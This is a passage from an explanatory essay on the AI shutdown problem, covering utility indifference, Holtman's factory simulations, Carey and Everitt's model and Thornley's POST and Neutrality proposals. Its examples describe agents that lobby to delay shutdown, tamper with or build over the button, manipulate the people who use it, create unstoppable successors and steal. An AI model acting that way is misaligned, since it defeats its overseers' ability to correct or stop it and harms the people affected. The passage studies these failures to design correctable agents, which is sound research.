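Critics often charge that indifferent agents act on the false belief that nobody will press the button. A U-agent doesn't hold this belief, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's work suggests that this is a weak defence. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same constant reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two agents behave alike for any event whose probability the agent can't affect, so accurate beliefs don't make the agent's bets any more sensible. The proof doesn't cover events that the agent can influence, as in the case of the arm.

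### Holtman's car factory

Holtman makes a stronger claim than the others, that his design meets all five of the 2015 requirements. He tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 timesteps. Petrol cars earn 2 each and electric cars earn 1. At the end of the sixth step, people press a button, after which each petrol car earns −2. The agent can make ten cars per step, or make nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbies for a later press. When its lobbying is powerful enough, it puts off the press for the whole run by lobbying once every five steps.

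Holtman's correction is the normal reward that the agent could have earned from its present state onwards, minus the reward that an agent pursuing only the shutdown goal could earn from the same state. With this correction, the agent never lobbied, however powerful its lobbying would have been. The agent calculates the correction from the state of the world at the time of the press, so tails counts as 0 even after a press, and the agent gains nothing from the coin-and-arm device.

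His answer on successors has two parts, and the first is stronger. He argues that the 2015 model keeps the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In his model the reward function is part of the world and the agent can change it. Suppose the normal goal is worth 100 at the time of the press and an intact shutdown agent could earn 20. The correction is 100 − 20 = 80, which brings the total after the press to 100. If the agent has tampered with its shutdown goal, its altered self may earn only 5 by the original standard. The correction is still 80, because it is calculated for an intact shutdown agent, so the total falls to 85. Because the agent bears this loss, it has a reason to keep its shutdown goal intact.

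This doesn't help with other machines. Even an intact shutdown agent would have to deal with a disobedient machine, which lowers the reward the agent could earn. The correction rises to match, and the 2015 failure returns. In Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent was indifferent between a second assembly line that it could stop and an equally expensive one that it couldn't. It also would not give up even one car to keep its ability to make electric cars, which it would need after the button press. In another run, it stopped production just before the press to improve a petrol line that it would never use.

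Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward whenever a shutdown agent in the current situation could earn less than some minimum, which he sets at 5. The agent then protects its electric production and builds the line that it can stop. Since the penalty doesn't depend on when the button is pressed, it gives the agent no reason to lobby. In effect, U_S now has some weight before the press, which is what the successor problem requires. But the weight acts only at the threshold, so an action that cut what the shutdown agent could earn from 200 to 6 would incur no penalty.

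He also tried applying only nine-tenths of the correction. The agent built the line that it could stop, but it began to lobby a little, because its total after a press is nine-tenths of the normal value plus one-tenth of the shutdown value, and without a press it is the whole normal value. A later press is therefore better for the agent whenever the normal value exceeds the shutdown value. A fixed-weight agent doesn't have this problem because it counts both values in the same proportions whether or not a press is likely.

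The claim to meet all five requirements also depends on how the button is built. The agent pressed or disabled the button if doing so made the factory even 1% more productive in that step, and was indifferent if production stayed the same. Holtman therefore proposes building the button so that tampering uses up resources. Carey had found a similar weakness in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), where a simple version of indifference left the agent willing to be shut down only if avoiding the button had some downside.

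The requirement on successors is the least secure. A subagent that makes only petrol engines, rather than whole cars, doesn't affect the shutdown reward, so the design doesn't make the agent give it a stop function. Holtman expects capable agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents anyway, because their plans may change, and he assumes this will be enough. That is plausible for a subagent the agent may later want to redirect, but less so for an easily built program with one job, which is the sort of case the 2015 theorem is about.

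### What indifferent agents don't protect

Carey and Everitt compare these designs in a single model. The AI makes a decision, a person then either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the AI makes a second decision. Shutdown counts as successful only if any subagents stop too. Their standard requires the AI to shut down when asked, and to make sure that the person asks whenever letting it continue would be worse than stopping it. It also requires that the AI can be stopped at any time without harm, so that it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

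They prove that utility indifference can meet a weak form of this standard, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the first action that best serves the normal goal also happens to leave the AI able to obey. The agent's goal doesn't ensure this, because it gives the agent no reason to look after equipment it would use only during a shutdown. If maintaining a shutdown mechanism takes any effort, the agent may let it decay. For causal indifference, it is enough that some policy exists under which the AI would obey, because the agent values being able to obey and will choose its first action accordingly. This confirms, in a more general setting, that the agent in the last row of the earlier table has a reason to build obedient successors.

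Neither design gives the AI a reason to keep the person well informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the AI to shut down or to continue, and will ask for what they want unless manipulated. Manipulating the person helps the AI do its normal task, but the person may then not ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, whose expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had been shut down.

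The manipulation serves the agent's normal goal, and the agent ignores its side effect on the person's request. Setting the button from outside can't help, because the agent then disregards every influence its actions have on the request, including harmful ones. Since the agent is indifferent to whether people press the button, it is also indifferent to whether they press it for good reasons. Carey and Everitt propose adding their three conditions as explicit constraints, but they acknowledge that two of these refer to what the person really values. If designers could specify those values, they would have much less need for an off-switch.

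### Two subagents that must agree

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell apply counterfactual valuation to an agent made up of two subagents. One pursues the normal goal and judges plans as if the button were set to "not pressed", while the other pursues shutdown and judges them as if it were set to "pressed". Both must agree on what the system does. Neither can gain by changing the chance of a press, since each treats the state of the button as settled. The shutdown goal influences decisions from the start, as it does with fixed weights, but the designers don't have to choose p.

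They must instead choose what happens when the subagents disagree. In the construction project, the obedient software is worth 100 to the normal subagent and 0 to the shutdown subagent, while the disobedient software is worth 101 and −1,000,000, respectively. If nothing gets built without an agreement, and both subagents value that outcome at 0, the shutdown subagent will refuse the disobedient software and the normal subagent will settle for 100. But if the disobedient software is already running and stays in place unless both agree to replace it, the normal subagent can refuse the replacement and keep its extra point.

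Dividing the system into subagents doesn't remove the weaknesses of counterfactual valuation. The normal subagent would still accept the stranger's deal, and the shutdown subagent would have no reason to object, because the deal lowers only U_N. Neither subagent would object to manipulation that helped with the normal task and left the system just as able to shut down.

Requiring the subagents to agree changes the form of the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers one plan to another only when neither subagent objects, and there is no default to fall back on, it has no preference between the two kinds of software. It would still have none if the disobedient software were worth 102 to the normal subagent, so the lack of preference is a preferential gap rather than indifference.

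## Incomplete preferences and the case that neutral agents allow shutdown

An agent made of two subagents can end up with preferential gaps as a by-product of its design. Thornley's proposal deliberately puts the gaps between trajectories that end in shutdown at different times. He arrived at the proposal through three theorems he proved in 2024 about agents that can influence their own shutdown button.

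### The theorems and their assumptions

Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose that these actions make the chance of a press 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. They change nothing else, so tampering is free. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
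- Its preferences are transitive.
- It looks ahead, predicting what it would choose at the next timestep and judging its present actions accordingly.
- It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the one and a lower chance of the other.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent to how probability is divided between them.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

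An agent that meets all six will act on any preference about the button, however weak. For example, if it prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will choose a 0.2 chance of a press over a 0.5 or 0.8 chance.

These assumptions don't include completeness, but the second theorem does assume it, and the earlier count of 36 pairs of short and long trajectories is based on that theorem. If an agent with complete and transitive preferences lacks a preference between a short trajectory and a long one, it must be indifferent between them. Adding a single fact to the long trajectory then gives the agent a reason to prevent a press, and removing one gives it a reason to cause a press. To keep the agent from tampering, its designers would have to keep the two trajectories exactly equal in value to it while its prospects kept changing.

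Thornley's third theorem covers cases where preventing shutdown takes effort the agent could have spent finding facts. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down straight after finding 50 facts and running for one more timestep in which it finds nothing. It then prefers finding no facts at first and 101 later to finding 50 and shutting down, so it would prevent shutdown even if doing so used up all the effort that would have found the 50 facts.

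Thornley looked through the assumptions of these theorems for one that a useful agent could violate. An agent would be of little use if it did not look ahead or did not want better chances of getting what it prefers. He could not see how intransitive preferences would stop an agent from tampering with the button. Training an agent to dislike tampering would violate the last assumption, but developers could not easily tell whether the dislike was strong and general enough. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or mislead the people who use the button. Utility indifference violates the first assumption, but it has the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

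The remaining assumption was completeness. Without it, an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. The proof of the second theorem then fails where it infers indifference from the lack of a preference, and an extra fact need not make the agent prefer one option. An agent with the right gaps in its preferences can satisfy all six assumptions of the first theorem and still have no preference to which the theorem applies.

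### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument and focuses on the last. He adds a stage to Thornley's model in which a person may, before the agent decides what to do about the button, ask it to shut down. The request can change the agent's behaviour in two ways, only one of which conflicts with that last assumption.

The agent may learn from a shutdown request that carrying on is riskier than it thought. Suppose it values shutting down at 0, carrying on successfully at 10 and a disaster at −1,000. If it thinks carrying on has a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster, it values carrying on at (0.999 × 10) − (0.001 × 1,000) = 8.99. If an urgent request raises that chance to 0.02, the value falls to (0.98 × 10) − (0.02 × 1,000) = −10.2. The agent now prefers shutdown, and Thornley's theorem implies that it will try to get the shutdown button pressed.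 Thorstad takes this to be the lesson of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an agent learns what people want from how they behave.

The agent may also care about respecting the request to stop. It then considers tampering with the button after the request worse than leaving the button alone, even if everything that follows is the same. Such an agent does not meet the last assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it.

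One difficulty is that an agent may act before anyone asks it to shut down. If it cuts off the channel through which a request would arrive, it has received no new evidence and disobeyed no request, so it is back in the situation Thornley models. An agent that cared about disasters would have a reason to keep the channel open, since a warning would be useful to it, but one that cared only about paperclips usually would not. The dispute therefore depends on what the agent cares about, and Thorstad says that anyone who assumes the agent is largely unconcerned with human preferences must defend that assumption.

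Thornley does not seem to have published a reply. His proposal is meant for cases where attempts to give an agent the right goals have failed, and its central argument uses an agent that cares only about paperclips. If Thorstad is right, such agents may be rarer than Thornley fears, and there is less need for the proposal, but that would not show that it fails to work.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

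Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

The length of a trajectory is the number of timesteps before the agent receives the shutdown signal. If a paperclip-making agent makes 5 paperclips, then 4, and then shuts down, its trajectory has length 2. An agent that satisfies POST prefers this trajectory to one where it makes 5 and then 3. It has no preference between this trajectory and one where it makes 6 paperclips and shuts down after one timestep, and it would still have none if the shorter trajectory contained a million paperclips. Most people have smaller gaps in preference. Someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint will choose readily if the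 mint is bad enough, but making either trajectory better or worse never gives the agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

An agent that lacks a preference between two trajectories chooses between them at random. The worry is that if such an agent sees resisting shutdown as a long trajectory and allowing it as a short one, it would sometimes resist.

Thornley answers that a capable agent never faces a choice of that kind. It is uncertain about the future, so it chooses between lotteries, and each option leaves some chance of every trajectory-length. Resisting shutdown might give a 0.01 chance of length 1 and a 0.99 chance of length 2, while allowing it gives the reverse. He calls these same-length lotteries because they give positive probability to the same set of lengths, although the probabilities are very different.

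He expects this because an agent that updates its beliefs by conditioning on its evidence can never again give positive probability to something it has ruled out. If it had ruled out shutdown at the next timestep, it would accept a bet that made it lose everything if shutdown happened and gain nothing otherwise. That would be a serious fault in a capable agent, and developers would have reason to train it away. But the argument depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, so it doesn't cover an agent that wrongly treats one way of resisting as certain to succeed.

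### Extending the condition to lotteries

Capable agents choose between lotteries, so Thornley needs a version of POST that applies to lotteries. In this version, the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers could train agents to satisfy this condition directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST and three further conditions.

One of these, Negative Dominance, covers lotteries with no trajectory-length in common. It requires that an agent prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. POST rules out every such preference because the trajectories differ in length, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

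Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder to compare. Suppose one option certainly earns $3 in a trajectory of length 1. Another has a two-thirds chance of earning $2 in a trajectory of length 1, and otherwise earns $5 in a trajectory of length 2. The $3 option is better where the lengths match, and the agent has no preference where they differ. Thornley shows that a general rule of preferring such options leads to cyclic preferences. The table gives six options, whose results depend on which of three equally likely states the world is in.

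| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Option A beats B in states 1 and 2, and the agent has no preference in state 3 because the lengths differ. Similarly, each later option beats the next in two states, with no preference in the other, and F beats A in the same way. An agent that followed the rule would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on to F, and would also prefer F to A.

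The remaining two conditions turn this into a proof. Acyclicity rules out preferences that form a cycle. Under Non-Arbitrariness, an agent with any preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths must have them in the clearest cases, where one option is better in nearly every state and worse in none. By adding states and options, Thornley can build a similar cycle from these cases, however strictly "nearly every" is defined. The agent therefore can't have any preferences between such lotteries.

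Non-Arbitrariness is the least secure of the three conditions. A trained agent might well have a few preferences that follow no general rule, and POST alone would not rule them out. Being able to train for the lottery condition directly matters because the derivation applies only to agents without such preferences.

### Why the agent won't pay to change when it shuts down

The argument needs one more assumption about how the agent behaves when it lacks a preference. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop that gives you a free ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. You have no preference between any of the flavours. The server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar. You would refuse, and you would also refuse if you had to pay the dollar only when one particular flavour came up.

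In general, an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes prefers not to shift probability between them if doing so makes at least one of the outcomes worse and none of them better. Thornley calls this condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts.

For an indifferent agent, the condition follows from ordinary expected utility. If every flavour is worth 5, spinning the wheel is worth 5 whatever the odds, so paying to change the odds can only leave the agent worse off. An agent with preferential gaps doesn't assign the flavours a common value, so Thornley has to argue for the condition separately. He imagines that on Mondays you may choose a flavour or spin the wheel, and that on Tuesdays you must spin but can pay to bias it. Someone who was happy to spin on Monday but paid on Tuesday would be behaving strangely, because paying suggests that they prefer some flavour, and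 they could have chosen that flavour on Monday.

He also expects training to encourage the condition. Suppose an agent fetches coffee, and a barista is equally likely to hand it either of two identical cups. If the agent bribes the barista to hand over the right-hand cup, it wastes its user's money, so training will discourage the bribe. The argument is less convincing for trajectory-lengths, because a user who doesn't care which cup arrives may still care a good deal how long the agent runs. Ordinary training might then reward the agent for spending resources to run longer, and the developers would have to train against that deliberately.

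Together with the lottery version of POST, the condition implies Neutrality, which says roughly that the agent never pays to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. More exactly, take two lotteries, X and Y, that give positive probability to the same lengths. Suppose that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y given each of those lengths, and strictly higher given at least one. Neutrality requires it to choose X reliably. The proof goes as follows:

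1. Divide X by trajectory-length. It gives the lottery X₁ with probability p₁, X₂ with probability p₂ and so on, where X₁ is what X offers given the shortest length, X₂ what it offers given the next shortest, and so on. Divide Y in the same way into Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on.
2. X₁, X₂ and the rest have different lengths, so the agent lacks a preference between any two of them.
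3. Moving from X to Y changes the probabilities from the p's to the q's. It also replaces each Xᵢ with a Yᵢ that is no better and, in at least one case, worse.
4. Moving from X to Y is therefore a costly shift of probability between outcomes among which the agent lacks a preference, so the agent prefers X.

The proof doesn't depend on the sizes of the p's and q's, as long as none is zero. Thornley also credits Sami Petersen with a different, unpublished derivation. Petersen groups trajectories that the agent can compare, and assumes that the agent prefers one lottery to another if it is at least as good given each group and better given some group. This derivation gets Neutrality from POST without the assumption about costly shifts.

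### The paperclip agent again

The agent that cares only about paperclips expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists shutdown and 1.2 if it allows shutdown, so it resists if it is an ordinary maximiser. If it is neutral, it compares the two options separately for each trajectory-length.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips given length 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips given length 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of length 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
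| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Whichever length the trajectory turns out to have, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting. Resisting gives up that paperclip only to make the longer trajectory more likely, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality allows shutdown.

Raising the stakes doesn't change this. If the second timestep were worth 1,000 paperclips instead of 2, an ordinary maximiser would expect 101 from allowing shutdown and 900 from resisting. The neutral agent would compare 1 with 0 and 1,001 with 1,000, and would still allow shutdown. A link between resisting and the number of paperclips it expects given a particular length could change its choice. For example, it might take its survival after resisting as evidence that it was powerful enough to make more paperclips.

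Negative Dominance implies that the agent doesn't prefer to resist shutdown, because the agent considers no outcome of resisting better than any outcome of allowing shutdown. But an agent that merely lacked a preference could choose at random, and would then sometimes resist. The argument therefore also needs the assumption about costly shifts, which makes the agent reliably allow shutdown.

Comparing options case by case can be a mistake when the choice affects which case arises. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thorstad raises a similar objection to agents that satisfy POST, comparing them to someone who decides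 not to pay taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off having kept the money.

Thornley replies that the reasoning fails in the windscreen case because you would rather lose $10 and have an intact windscreen than keep the $10 and have a smashed one. His agent does not similarly prefer making 2 paperclips in a trajectory of length 2 to making 1 in a trajectory of length 1, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. But its users may want it to keep running, and Thorstad's comparison is stronger as a complaint about how useful the agent is to them.

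### From Neutrality to allowing shutdown

To generalise from this example, Thornley introduces a condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly, or ReSIC. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it that

- gives positive probability to the same trajectory-lengths,
- is at least as good, in the agent's view, given each of those lengths, and
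- is better given at least one of them.

He also assumes that an agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and that it picks at random from the options that remain. He calls this Maximality.

If ReSIC holds in a situation, then for each way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing shutdown is related to it as X is to Y in the definition of Neutrality. The agent therefore prefers that way of allowing shutdown, so by Maximality it never chooses to resist. Giving the agent a cleverer way to resist makes no difference if ReSIC still holds, because the agent will prefer some way of allowing shutdown to that one too.

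How often ReSIC holds depends on the world and the agent's goals. Thornley thinks it almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for what it values. A parallel condition is that seeking shutdown is costly, and where it holds, a neutral agent won't try to cause a press either. Both conditions can hold for an agent with almost any goal, but not for one that values resisting or seeking shutdown for its own sake.

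Losing even a hundredth of a paperclip would deter a neutral agent from resisting shutdown. If the paperclip agent were an ordinary maximiser, it would resist unless doing so meant giving up at least 1.6 paperclips, and it would give up far more if the second timestep were more valuable. This makes penalties more useful than Soares and colleagues found them. A penalty doesn't have to outweigh any incentive to run longer, because a neutral agent has none, so even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting can help. Thornley suggests training agents to have such an aversion, and also having people pledge to stop trading with agents that they catch resisting.

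However, the result no longer holds if resisting shutdown uses no resources. Suppose that disabling the button leaves the number of paperclips unchanged given every trajectory-length. Neutrality then doesn't determine the choice, and the agent may disable the button. Holtman's agent was indifferent in the same circumstances, which is why he wanted buttons that use up resources when an agent tampers with them. Thornley also relies on resistance using up resources, although he expects that it usually will without any special design.

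### A factory on top of the button

An agent can resist shutdown as a by-product of something it already wants to do. In one of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of the only button that shuts it down. Building there takes no resources away from making paperclips, so if it counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false.

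Neutrality may even require the agent to build over the button. Suppose the site there allows 100 paperclips per timestep and the next best site allows 99. The agent compares 100 with 99 for a trajectory of length 1, and 200 with 198 for length 2. The site over the button is better at both lengths, so the agent won't accept fewer paperclips to preserve its operators' access to the button.

Thornley regards this as accidental resistance, because the agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown and would have left the button alone if it had been elsewhere. He proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. If a convenient site had an independent one-in-ten chance of blocking each of four mechanisms, it would block all four about once in 10,000 times. The same precaution would be much weaker against an agent that wanted to stay on, since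 such an agent would look for each mechanism in turn.

The calculation assumes that the mechanisms fail independently. That is reasonable for one factory, but a project that took over a region's power supply or drove everyone out could disable all of them at once. Persuasion may also make them fail together, because every mechanism needs someone who wants to use it. Like the indifferent agents in Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a neutral agent would have a reason to manipulate people if this helped with its task given each trajectory-length. Extra buttons would not remove that reason, so the agent's developers would have to change what it values among trajectories of the same length, for instance by training it to dislike manipulation. Thornley treats the new agents that a neutral agent might build as a separate concern.

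### Why a gap needs no compensation

Under utility indifference, the correcting term has to change whenever the agent's expected utility from continuing changes. If an agent that expects to make 3 paperclips by continuing finds enough wire to make 1,000, the term has to rise by 997.

An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between the longer trajectory and the shorter one. Finding the wire improves the longer trajectory, but the agent still doesn't prefer it. Nobody has to work out what utility to assign to shutdown, and the utility function needs no term to keep the two trajectories equal. In particular, it needs no minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. A minus sign there caused the U-agent's successor problem.

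The gap also breaks the chain of preferences in Thornley's third theorem. The fact-finding agent gave up 50 facts to prevent shutdown because it was indifferent between stopping after finding them and running for one more empty timestep. Those two trajectories have different lengths, so an agent that satisfies POST has a gap between them. It can still be patient, preferring 101 facts later to 50 now if both trajectories have length 2. But that preference and the gap together don't imply that it prefers 101 facts in a longer trajectory to 50 in a shorter one.

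Without the compensation, a neutral agent still resembles the U-agent in how it values actions. It judges each action by what it expects given each trajectory-length, and the U-agent's managing of the news depended on this kind of conditional valuation.

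## Neutrality+, usefulness and recklessness

An agent that never gives anything up to change when it shuts down might still be useless. Agents that satisfy POST can have almost any preferences among trajectories of the same length, however, and Thornley gives this as one reason to expect that some of them will be useful. For example, he replaces the paperclip agent with an agent that prefers whichever same-length trajectory leaves more money in its user's bank account. But even a simple investment involves a choice that Neutrality doesn't settle.

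### Exploit or Invest

The agent can exploit an opportunity, which earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second. Or it can invest, which earns nothing at the first timestep and $3 at the second. Either way, there is a 0.01 chance that it shuts down before the second timestep.

| | Exploit | Invest |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars given length 1 (probability 0.01) | 1 | 0 |
| Dollars given length 2 (probability 0.99) | 1 | 3 |
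| Expected dollars | 1 | 2.97 |

An ordinary maximiser invests, but a neutral agent may do either, because exploiting is better given length 1 and investing is better given length 2. Raising the return on investing to $3 million wouldn't change this, since exploiting would still be a dollar better given length 1.

Any plan with an early loss and a later gain has this structure, because the agent may shut down before the gain arrives. Examples include repairing a tool before using it and reading the instructions first. Neutrality does not determine whether the agent will choose such plans.

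### Adding up the lengths

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each length *l*, let u_l be a utility function that represents the agent's preferences among lotteries whose trajectories all have that length. Let X₁ be what lottery X offers given length 1, X₂ what it offers given length 2, and so on. Now take two lotteries, X and Y, that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. Neutrality+ requires the agent to choose X reliably if

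u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

The score doesn't include the probabilities of the lengths. If a dollar counts as one unit at each length, exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Uncertainty about the payoff at a given length still matters. If the investment had only a 50% chance of paying $3 at the second timestep, it would score 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, and the agent would exploit instead.

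The functions u₁, u₂ and so on exist only if the agent's preferences among lotteries of the same length satisfy the usual expected utility axioms, including completeness. This is compatible with POST, where the preference gaps are between lengths rather than within them.

These functions have no common unit yet. Each has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, like a temperature scale. The choice of zero doesn't affect the comparison, since adding a constant to u₁ adds the same amount to both sides, but the choice of unit does. If a dollar at length 1 counted three times as much as a dollar at length 2, exploiting would score 3 + 1 = 4 and beat investing.

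To fix the units, Thornley uses a condition that he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It compares lotteries such as these:

- **Early:** a 0.5 chance of $1 in a trajectory of length 1, and a 0.5 chance of $0 in a trajectory of length 2.
- **Late:** a 0.5 chance of $0 in a trajectory of length 1, and a 0.5 chance of $1 in a trajectory of length 2.

The two lotteries give each length the same probability and differ only in which length comes with the dollar. If the agent is indifferent between them, a dollar makes the same difference to its utility at both lengths.

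Developers can choose the units by training this indifference into the agent. They first train it to pick at random between Early and Late. They then train it to respond to any improvement in either one, so that if the $1 in Early becomes $2, it reliably takes Early. Without the second stage, the random choices might come from a preferential gap, in which case they would not show how much a dollar counts at each length.

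The units can differ between lengths. Developers who want length 1 to count half as much as length 2 can make an extra dollar at length 1 worth the same as an extra 50 cents at length 2. For any two lengths, a single pair of lotteries is enough to set the rate of exchange. Thornley proves that, under the conditions he uses to derive Neutrality+, every other suitable pair gives the same rate.

### How the proof works

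Besides Neutrality and the yardstick, the proof needs transitivity and a weak independence condition. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two lotteries that give each length the same probability. Under the independence condition, it stays indifferent if we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

When the option with the higher total is at least as good given every length, Neutrality is enough by itself. In the investment example it isn't, because exploiting has the lower total but is better given length 1. The proof connects the two options through a pair of extra lotteries, each with an even chance of length 1 or length 2. With a dollar worth one unit at both lengths, they could be:

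| Lottery | Dollars given length 1 | Dollars given length 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| B | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

1. Investing is as good as A given length 1 and better given length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers investing to A.
2. B differs from A only by moving a dollar from length 2 to length 1. The dollar counts the same at both lengths, so by the yardstick the agent is indifferent between A and B.
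3. B is as good as exploiting given length 1 and better given length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers B to exploiting.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to exploiting.

The probabilities don't affect the first and third steps. Investing has a 0.99 chance of length 2 and A has a 0.5 chance, but this difference doesn't matter under Neutrality. When there are more than two lengths, the proof moves utility between two of them at a time, and the independence condition ensures that each move leaves the agent indifferent.

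Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences among lotteries with the same possible trajectory lengths, and Thornley has argued that a competent agent faces only choices between such lotteries once deployed. If so, its preferential gaps would show only in training, where developers can make it choose between trajectories of different lengths. After deployment, the gaps affect its choices indirectly, by making it ignore the probability of each length.

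### Acting as if the chance of shutdown were fixed

An expected-utility maximiser weights its expected utility given each length by the probability of that length, which its actions may affect. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+, which Thornley calls a neutral+ agent, in effect uses constant weights that its developers chose when they fixed the units. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect the chance of shutting down at any given time, whereas a U-agent behaves like one that is certain nobody will press the button.

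Neither agent needs to hold the belief it seems to act on. Thornley prefers this to training an agent to believe something false about shutdown, because that agent might discover its mistake or change its other beliefs to fit the false one. For example, it might revise its beliefs about physics until they implied that shutdown was impossible.

He also claims an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which will make long-term investments even when they are extremely likely to shut down before the return arrives. The advantage is real but depends on the weights. The table shows what investing is worth to several agents at two probabilities of early shutdown, with each pair of weights scaled to sum to 1. Exploiting is worth 1 in every case.

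| Agent | Value of investing, 0.01 chance of early shutdown | Value of investing, 0.95 chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | 2.97 | 0.15 |
| U-agent | 3 | 3 |
| Neutral+, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Neutral+, weights 0.01 and 0.99 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Neutral+, weights 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The U-agent values investing at 3 in both columns because it considers only what happens if the button isn't pressed. Developers can choose how much weight a neutral+ agent gives to early shutdown, but that weight stays fixed when the agent learns how likely early shutdown is. If they choose 0.01 for early shutdown and 0.99 for the alternative, and the operators later announce that they will probably switch the agent off tomorrow, the agent will believe them but still invest, because its weight on early shutdown is still 0.01.

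Thornley suggests imagining how you would behave if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at each moment. You would still make long-term investments, but you wouldn't bother trying to stay alive. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because if a doctor gave you a month to live, you would probably stop saving for retirement, whereas a neutral+ agent would keep saving. The agent is more like someone who estimated their odds of survival once and never revised them.

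This disregard applies only to the shutdown signal. In one of Thornley's examples, a rubbish-collecting robot must decide when to cross a busy road, and the signal will come after four timesteps whatever it does. If it crosses now, it is equally likely to earn 1 at each timestep or to be hit by a car and earn nothing, for an expected total of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns nothing at the first timestep and 1 at each of the other three, for a total of 3. Being hit doesn't shorten the trajectory, so the robot compares 3 with 2 and waits.

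That is sensible with traffic, but it makes the definition of the signal important. If an operator stops the robot by pulling out its battery, without sending the signal, this affects the robot's utility just as being hit by a car would, so the robot would have a reason to guard its battery. Thornley recommends several independent shutdown mechanisms as a safeguard against accidental resistance, and using any of them would have to count as sending the signal.

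### Work or Steal

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the agent with the banking goal can work, which adds $1 to its user's account at the first timestep, or steal, which adds $2. It has a 0.01 chance of shutting down early if it works and a 0.99 chance if it steals. If it is still running at the second timestep, it adds another $100.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
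| Dollars given length 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dollars given length 2 | 101 | 102 |
| Probability of length 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Expected dollars | 100 | 3 |

Stealing is a dollar better given each length, so the agent steals. It would still steal if the second timestep were worth a million dollars. This follows from Neutrality alone, so developers can't prevent it by choosing different weights for the lengths.

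The paperclip agent allowed shutdown for the same reason. Neutrality doesn't depend on how an agent would stay on, so an agent that won't give up anything to stay on by defying its operators won't give up anything to stay on by refraining from robbery either.

The threat of shutdown therefore can't deter the theft, though a threat to take the money back might. If the operators recover the $2 whenever the theft leads to an early shutdown, stealing is worth 0 given length 1 and 102 given length 2. With equal weights, working and stealing tie. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, which suited the investment, working is worth 100 and stealing is worth 100.98. The agent still steals, because it gives a weight of only 0.01 to losing the money, which would happen 99 times in 100.

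### Whether retraining is an answer

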